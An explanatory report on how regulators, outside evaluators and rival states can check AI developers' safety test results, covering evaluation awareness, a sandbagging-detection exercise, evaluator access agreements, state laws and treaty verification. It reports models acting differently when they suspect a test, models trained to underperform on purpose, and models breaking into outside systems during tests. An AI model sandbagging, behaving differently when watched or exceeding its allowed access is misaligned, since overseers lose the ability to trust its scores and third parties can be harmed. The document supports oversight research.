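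Being tested can make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with anonymised records of similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test, Respecting Warnings, checks whether a model stops at a barrier such as an access restriction. All six models stopped less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points.

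The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their success depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their work, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases and real cases were only roughly matched, and six models are a small sample, but the gap was in the same direction for every model.

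Alarming results about a model's behaviour are harder to take at face value if it may have acted differently because it was being tested. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs of a simulated hacking test by UK AISI, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake, but UK AISI doesn't yet know whether this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. A capability test doesn't have this problem, because an attack that works in a realistic simulation demonstrates the skill whatever the model believed.

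There is strong evidence that models behave differently when tested, but it mostly concerns their conduct rather than their capabilities. None of these evaluators reports a commercial model that hid a dangerous capability of its own accord. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to further any long-term goal. But Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

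### One team hides, another searches

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two, Cedar and Oak, to underperform on certain tests unless a secret condition was met, which let the referee confirm their hidden abilities. The other three did not sandbag, though two had harmless quirks such as switching languages. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

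The blue team got the weights and the test results but no information about the training. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that it gave:

| Model | What it was | Before training access | With training access |
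|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest and weak, but made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team caught Oak, one of the two sandbagging models, but missed the other, Cedar, and falsely accused all three honest models. It concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. In the second phase, it caught Cedar but missed Oak, and falsely accused two honest models. The team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. The team may have exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a successful accusation.

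Reading transcripts worked in an easier practice game, where it exposed one of two sandbagging models and led to no false accusations. In the real game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers but found plenty that seemed suspicious in the honest models' answers. An AI reviewer thought Baobab's 49.9% on a science test was suspiciously close to half. Yew's mistakes looked deliberate because the team expected a larger model to do better, but Yew was only a padded copy of a small model that the team already had and trusted.

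Prompting did no better. The blue team tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected jumps in scores. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking tasks, which was a correct clue, but some honest models gained more from prompting than Cedar did.

Probes were more promising. A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, in this case to detect deception. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tests. But the honest models' quirks also set off the probes, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results.

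The method that worked best was to train the suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, which a stronger model had written. This brought out Cedar's full ability. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training on other kinds of task helped against Cedar's broad underperformance but not Oak's narrow underperformance, and training the models not to refuse didn't raise either one's score.

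Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The size of a gain can also mislead, since Oak had been holding back only about 13 points on the hacking tasks.

The exercise had one blue team and, in the final game, two sandbagging models made from the same Llama model, so it can't give reliable detection rates. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to underperform in this way may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of its own goals.

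### What the defences ask of the company

A regulator can use training to measure what a model can do without deciding whether anyone cheated. If one worked example raises Heron's virology score from 22% to 45%, the regulator should base its decision on 45%, because one example can't have taught the model much virology. Baobab's improvement was a false alarm for someone looking for sandbagging, but it would still give the regulator a better estimate of the model's ability.

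The company has to give the regulator Heron's weights to train a copy, or train the copy itself under supervision. An enclave would need to record that the trained copy started from the committed weights. The training also requires worked examples. Taylor and colleagues got theirs from a stronger model, but if the model being tested is the strongest available, human experts would have to write them. Heron's examples would contain dangerous knowledge, and the trained copy might be more dangerous than the original, so both would need to be stored carefully and eventually deleted.

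Access to activations is a smaller request. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators can run any process they like on a model without being able to copy its parameters. A regulator could then use probes on Heron, and could try to suppress the activations associated with recognising a test to see whether the score changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such interventions changed models' safety-related behaviour.

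To find out what a model can do, an independent evaluator needs time, computing power and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The company should also let the evaluator read the model's full reasoning. Apollo could compare Astra's awareness of being tested only with GPT-5.5's, because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

A company needs records of real use to make its tests resemble it. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending with simulated tools. Astra's endings received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol's received 73. When an AI judge compared Astra's endings with the originals, it mistook Astra's for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

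The models still sometimes recognised the simulation as a test. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that expressed awareness didn't cause the improvement, but the models may also have been aware without expressing it. A company also has to keep rebuilding such tests, because an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's report on OpenAI's account.

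Comparing a test with deployment records, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the nearest equivalent to measuring a Volkswagen's exhaust on the road. The company has to give an outsider access to its customers' conversations, or at least let the outsider choose which records the company analyses, since otherwise the company could leave out unfavourable ones. Nobody can make this comparison before launch, when regulators most want an answer. It also works much better for common behaviour than for rare abilities. Few customers ask Heron for help with a biological weapon, and filters block many of those who do, so years of harmless records would reveal little about whether Heron's 22% was genuine.

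## Who should check a company's results, and with what access?

To find out whether someone made Heron underperform on its tests, a regulator would want a copy of the model that the regulator can train, the model's full reasoning, and records of its real-world use. Heron's maker controls all three, so unless the law requires otherwise, the company decides who may check its results and how much they see.

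### The checkers and who pays them

Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, so neither institute needs the companies' money. But both need a company's permission to test a closed model before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with them as voluntary, so a company can let one lapse. CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

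METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though it accepts free access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months. A company therefore can't pressure METR by threatening to withhold payment, but it can stop inviting METR to evaluate its models. METR lists twelve evaluations of American models, all done in partnership with the developer, and three of Chinese models, none involving the developer. An evaluator that wants access to the next unreleased American model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

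AVERI, another non-profit, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research and preparation for advanced AI at OpenAI (MINT, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Former insiders know where to look, but they may also have friends at the companies they examine or own shares in them.

Commercial auditors depend on the company more obviously. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In financial auditing, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million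 in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, so an honest audit could have cost it both. Enron collapsed the next year, after its accounts proved false.

Rival companies that check each other's results pay their own costs and know how to test a model. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but either could have ended the exchange at any time.

| Checker | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish | How a company can shut it out |
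|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, within the agreed access | The institute; companies also print results in system cards | Let the agreement lapse, unless the weights are public |
| Non-profits such as METR | Mainly donors | The evaluator, within the agreed scope | The evaluator, under contract terms that vary widely | Decline to sign or renew |
| Commercial auditors such as Faculty | The company under review | The auditor and the company together | Depends on the contract | Hire a different auditor |
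| Rival companies | Each pays its own costs | The rival | Both, by mutual consent | Withdraw access |

A company would find it hard to exclude a government institute with a legal right of entry, and the institute wouldn't need the company's money. None of the checkers in the table has both advantages.

### What each level of access can confirm

With an ordinary account, a checker can test the product that customers use, measure how often Heron currently refuses dangerous requests, and notice if its answers later change. But when Heron refuses a request, the checker can't tell whether it could have answered correctly.

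A version without safeguards removes that obstacle. If such a version of Heron also scores 22%, the checker can rule out open refusals as the explanation, but not underperformance that is harder to detect. The checker still has to trust the company's claim that this version came from the same base model as the product.

A checker with the model's weights can compare hashes, train a copy on worked examples and look for signs of deception in the activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this "white-box" access because models can now recognise tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Apollo, METR and CAISI currently lack both the time and the model access for rigorous testing.

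None of this would reveal that the company ran the test twenty times and published the lowest score. A checker needs internal records to find that out, preferably ones kept by someone outside the evaluation team. Suppose the bills for computing time list 200 evaluation runs of Heron, and the company left 20 of them out of the file it gave the auditor. If the auditor picks 30 of the billed runs at random and asks for their results, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is a missing run.

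Records can also be incomplete by accident. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling files requested by METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR's request led Anthropic to correct its account before METR had read the files.

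A company's employees can point a checker to records that it wouldn't have thought to request. For example, an employee might mention that a second team got a higher score, and the checker could then look for that run. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews turn up such leads only if employees feel free to speak, which is why METR later asked for private ones.

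### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding framework, proposes that outside experts with deep, secure access to confidential information should verify what leading developers claim about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole organisation as well as its models, and would keep checking as the risks change.

The framework grades such audits by AI Assurance Level, from 1 to 4. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, much as outside testers do now, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Access and scrutiny increase with each level. At level 4, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

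The grades would help readers tell a brief audit from a thorough one. At present, a company may describe both a four-day test and an eleven-week investigation as "independent evaluation" in a press release, and readers have to check the details to see the difference. A grade wouldn't make the auditor independent, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, and on the alternatives. All developers could, for example, pay into a common fund and an outside body could assign the auditors, so that no company could pick a lenient one.

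The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, its access and what it discloses about both. The standard recommends at least 20 working days for many evaluations. It binds only evaluators who adopt it, and a company can still choose one who hasn't.

### Two reviews of one risk report

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues from its own tests and records that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report, with very different access for each.

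*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the report's arguments made sense, but not whether the evidence behind them was genuine. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that didn't alter the review's conclusions. Readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed it, and a company could have vetoed a draft of some other review without the public ever finding out.

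The other section dealt with how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for this, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic reported that its models hadn't reached this threshold, and METR spent 11 weeks examining the claim with access to internal test scores, information about training and the people who build the models.

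METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

An outsider with only a customer account could not have checked Anthropic's claim that progress has sped up. Since October 2025, scores on the company's index of benchmark results have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Much of the evidence for that figure came from models Anthropic hadn't released, including several of the newest. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one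 jump.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is just short of the threshold, and the gap is well within the uncertainty. The estimate is for October, while the risk report covered July, so "plausible" seems the right word. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, went further and wrote that the line for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

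Some of the evidence is weak, such as employees' estimates in informal polls and interviews that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the 12-fold estimate is still based on employees' impressions.

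The public can't weigh the stronger evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of what METR found most convincing. It also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Relying on METR is still better than relying on Anthropic, because METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic on the main point.

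METR's access has varied from one review to the next. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR reviewed, relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 12 September by promising the same.

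The negotiations were difficult, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators explain what they couldn't see. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

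Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge.

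OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Duration or extent | What may limit its publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
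| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run at first | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | It can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Continuing collaboration | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some lessons |

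Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

These are serious evaluators working on important problems, and no law required OpenAI to admit them. But they have less access than employees do. They can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's work is the most relevant to self-reported results, because Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's tests are any good. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow it with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

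A dispute over staff had already damaged confidence in OpenAI's plans. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but whoever is, people who still work at OpenAI may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

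By late November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started a set of short pilots.

### The companies' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". Its members have good reasons for the qualification, because the facts that matter for safety are often ones a competitor would value highly, such as details of how Anthropic trains its models. To judge whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for instance, METR had to look at how that research is done.

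Each outsider with access gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A small non-profit holding a developer's weights would attract more determined attackers and struggle to match the developer's security. This is a strong argument for having evaluators work on the company's premises and machines, as METR does at Anthropic. Some findings are also dangerous in themselves, such as which questions about pathogens get past the filters.

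None of these reasons justifies letting a company approve an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic can protect a training method by removing the paragraph that describes it, and a competitor can't copy anything from the sentence "we think the threshold was plausibly crossed". Redactions can still do harm, as with the evidence behind METR's 80% figure. A second evaluator, under the same confidentiality terms, could read the unredacted version and publish whether it agreed.

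### Does access lead to evidence, and evidence to action?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results from the access companies have promised. An evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and a hundred interviews and still learn little about whether a particular score is genuine. To verify Heron's 22%, the evaluator would have to decide in advance what would count against the company's claim, such as an unreported run above 30% or a large gain from one worked example, and then look for it. Otherwise the company can advertise the evaluator's presence as reassurance. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's scheme will provide meaningful oversight.

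Companies also have to respond to what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classed 179 of these findings as significant risks, and for 154 of them (86%) they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response meant a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction that the company attributed to the finding. The researchers also checked whether governments had taken up 211 adverse findings in public policy. Governments had taken up 40, and only one case led to binding action.

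Companies may have acted on some of the 154 warnings behind the 86% figure, since a developer can repair a weakness without announcing it or crediting the people who found it. Some secrecy about security faults is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to distinguish a quiet repair from no repair. They would need a rule that the company must answer each serious finding, and a second test to confirm the fix. The researchers recommend borrowing such mechanisms from the regulation of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

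### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises the risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If Heron's maker had hidden nineteen worse runs, the attorney general could argue that its 22% was misleading and seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company would have a defence if it had acted in good faith and its statement was reasonable at the time.

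The attorney general would first have to learn about the other runs, most likely from an employee, since SB 53 requires no independent audit. The law protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior in the company about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law doesn't list outside evaluators as protected recipients, so a researcher who takes the same concern to METR or Apollo has much less legal protection, even though an evaluator is often best placed to understand the problem.

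A developer can also reduce its exposure by promising less, because SB 53 punishes false statements about whether a company follows its published framework, and the company writes that framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the companies' lobbying, that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

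New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state attorney general will be able to sue a large developer for false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and its officials could notice an inconsistency. The state's general employment law protects workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about a breach of law or a danger to public safety. As in California, this protection does not cover reports to an evaluator.

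Illinois goes further on discovery, because its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which will give someone other than an employee a regular reason to look at the records. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its written procedures could approve Heron's report without finding the other nineteen runs, but one who samples the computing bills would probably find them. The penalties for deceiving the auditor will matter as much as the audit, because a company that risks only a small fine might prefer to hide the runs. Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects employees who in good faith report a breach of law to the government or within the company.

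Two California bills from 2025 would regulate the organizations that check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court if its model caused harm. These bodies would probably discover a false result only if they tested the models themselves, and they would compete for developers' business, which rewards leniency. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also let people report auditors' misconduct and protect auditors' employees who report wrongdoing. Neither bill is mainly about punishing developers for false scores.

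The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model on the EU market, appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when asked. A company that hands over one run and withholds nineteen should count as supplying incomplete information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

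EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act through their employer or to the authorities, and in some circumstances those who go public. It is less certain how much this helps an employee in San Francisco. The AI Office's powers apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also promise not to retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities. The AI Office receives their safety reports and can compare them with its own test results. Its power to test models is recent, and how well it deters misreporting will depend on whether the Office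 hires enough people who can run difficult evaluations.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these arrangements. NPR reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a pledge to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, so it can't give employees legal protection, and it sets no penalty for a false result. An auditor could discover a false result, but the company chooses the auditor and negotiates what the auditor may see.

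Ordinary law fills part of that gap. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation of the AI companies, can act against firms that deceive their customers, and a false benchmark score in an advertisement could count as deception. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over materially false statements in such a filing, and federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. These laws work better against inflated scores than against falsely low ones, because customers and investors seldom lose money when a model knows more about virology than its developer reported.

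A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, would override significant parts of the state laws if passed. Thezvi considers it stronger in some ways than an existing federal proposal and weaker in others, and doubts that it would clearly be better than passing nothing.

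## How could rival states check each other's results?

A state attorney general can sue a company over a false report, but no court has that kind of power over both the United States and China. If one of them reported a false test result under a treaty, the other could impose sanctions, restrict exports or stop complying itself. Baker and colleagues hope that the threat of such responses would be enough to deter false reports.

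A state can also cheat in ways that a company can't. Its government can order the chip designer, the cloud company and the developer to work together, and its intelligence service can help them hide what they are doing. Most of the checks described so far rely on at least one of these parties being honest. When AVERI tested Gemini in an enclave, for example, it relied on Intel, NVIDIA and Google. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust those companies, and an American inspector would feel the same about a machine built with Huawei's chips.

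The state being inspected also suspects the Verifier, because an inspector may be a spy trying to steal the model weights. But unlike ordinary customers, states can agree to let each other's inspectors into their buildings.

### A true result and a hidden model

Suppose Heron's home country has signed a treaty against the large-scale use of any model that scores above 30% on a test of weapons knowledge. The country declares Heron and reports its score of 22%. A rival's inspectors repeat the test and confirm the score. But the country is still breaking the treaty, because it is also using a stronger model that it trained in a secret data centre. The inspectors could not have discovered that model by testing Heron.

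Baker and colleagues therefore divide the problem into claims that the Verifier has to check separately:

1. The state produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says.
2. Those models have the properties that the state claims, such as a score below the limit.
3. The state has no undeclared large-scale computing.

They split the third claim into two, making four subgoals, because a state can secretly use a data centre its rival knows about or build a hidden one. "Large-scale" means thousands of advanced AI chips running for several months. The state would declare its model weights, training data, code and use of computing confidentially, through technology that lets the Verifier test the declaration without reading it.

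A rival that just wants to know whether Heron scored 22% needs to check only the first two claims, but verifying compliance with a treaty that limits what a country may build or use requires checking all of them.

A treaty is only as strong as the check that is easiest to evade. Suppose inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a lie about how a model was made or a false test result, but only a 30% chance of catching undeclared computing. The average across the three is 70%, but a state that wants to cheat will choose undeclared computing and face a 30% chance of being caught. Raising the other two figures to 99% would not change this. Adding two more independent ways of finding undeclared computing, each with a 30% chance of success, would raise the chance of catching it to about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

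This weak-link rule is an approximation. A secret data centre is expensive, so a state might prefer a cheaper violation with a higher risk. It might also combine several small violations, each too small to notice.

Whether a 30% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on how much a state loses if it is caught. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* borrows a rule from cryptography, under which a party that wants to keep its cheating secret will be deterred if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The loss therefore has to be more than 3.3 times the expected gain if the chance of detection is 30%, but only about 1.5 times if it is 66%.

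The breakdown leaves out small amounts of computing, which is a serious gap for test results. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule covering 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. Teaching a finished model to do badly on biology could take much less computing than building the model, so inspectors might confirm nearly all of Heron's training and miss the part that lowered its score.

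*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also raises concerns about small data centres. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small ones as well as large ones.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe more than 20 checking methods and arrange the strongest into six layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four subgoals, so a fault in one would not leave the Verifier with nothing. They don't grade the layers on a scale, but they do say how ready each one is:

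| Layer | How it works | What it could show about a test result | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | The Prover's own AI chips record and sign what they run | Which weights and which test produced the score, and whether there were other runs | Probably possible to evade until research advances a lot |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data passing between chips | Whether the machines ran only the declared work | The same, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
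| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, temperature and similar signs of activity | Whether a large amount of computing is missing from the declaration | The same, and somebody has to make and install the sensors |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through an agreed programme | That someone rigged the test or hid a model | Ready to use, but of uncertain reliability |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | The same | Needs little preparation, but depends on how well people lie |
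| Intelligence | A state uses informants, intercepted messages and hacking | The same, without the other side's consent | Already in use, but of uncertain reliability |

Chip features could reveal the most about a test. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job. If the Prover could neither delete a certificate nor avoid creating one, the Verifier could count all of Heron's test runs, including any the company did not report. An ordinary enclave can't provide this count because it has no record of runs elsewhere.

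The hardware isn't secure enough yet. Intel reports 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for secure enclaves and related features. Some flaws can't be repaired once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate devices, which engineers can design for security and attach to existing machines. But they reveal how the machines were used rather than what a model scored. A tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the Prover shares the key. Sensors estimate the amount of computing from power use, and their margin of error could hide extra test runs. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the sensors are accurate to within 5%, they could miss about a million chip-hours, and twenty extra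 runs of a 300-question test would need a tiny fraction of that.

The layers that rely on people need no new technology, and they work better against a secret training project than against a rigged test because more people would know about the project. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on the first Gemini models lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. If only five people knew that someone had tampered with Heron's test, the chance would be about 5%. Real people don't decide independently, and a government can choose loyal staff and watch them, so the true chances could be much lower.

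To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors would ask only narrow questions agreed in advance, which would protect other secrets. Staff could also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, since tampering with chips or altering their design also requires people. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know what a developer is doing.

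The two reports differ on how useful intelligence gathering is. Baker and colleagues describe it as a layer that could help with every subgoal, and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues argue that states can't reliably find out what computations a rival is running, so checks without the rival's cooperation are of limited use. Both can be right, because spies have a fair chance of hearing about a large secret data centre but much less chance of learning whether a harness cut Heron's answers short.

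### A test in a mutually trusted cluster

Taps and sensors only watch, so they can't produce a score that the rival would believe. For that, Baker and colleagues propose a mutually trusted cluster, a small computing facility whose security both sides have checked. A test of Heron there could run as follows:

1. The two governments agree on the harness, the grader, the number of attempts and the exact form of the result.
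2. The Verifier supplies the computers, guards them against tampering and operates them.
3. The Prover controls the space around them. It monitors every cable, blocks radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure called a Faraday cage, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device.
4. The Prover brings in Heron's weights and training records, whose hashes it has already declared. The Verifier brings in its questions.
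5. The cluster repeats randomly chosen stretches of Heron's training, to check that the weights came from the declared process.
6. The cluster runs the test and marks the answers.
7. The Prover checks that the outgoing message has the agreed form and length, then lets it through.
8. Both sides make sure that no copy of the weights or the questions remains on equipment that the other will keep.

This arrangement works because the two sides worry about different things. The Verifier supplies the computers because it worries that they could otherwise produce a false score, while the Prover controls what leaves the room to keep the weights from leaking. The Prover doesn't have to trust the computers as long as nothing unexpected can get out.

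A state needs to disclose very little information. A verdict of "above the limit" or "below the limit" is a single bit, which is even less than a score would reveal.

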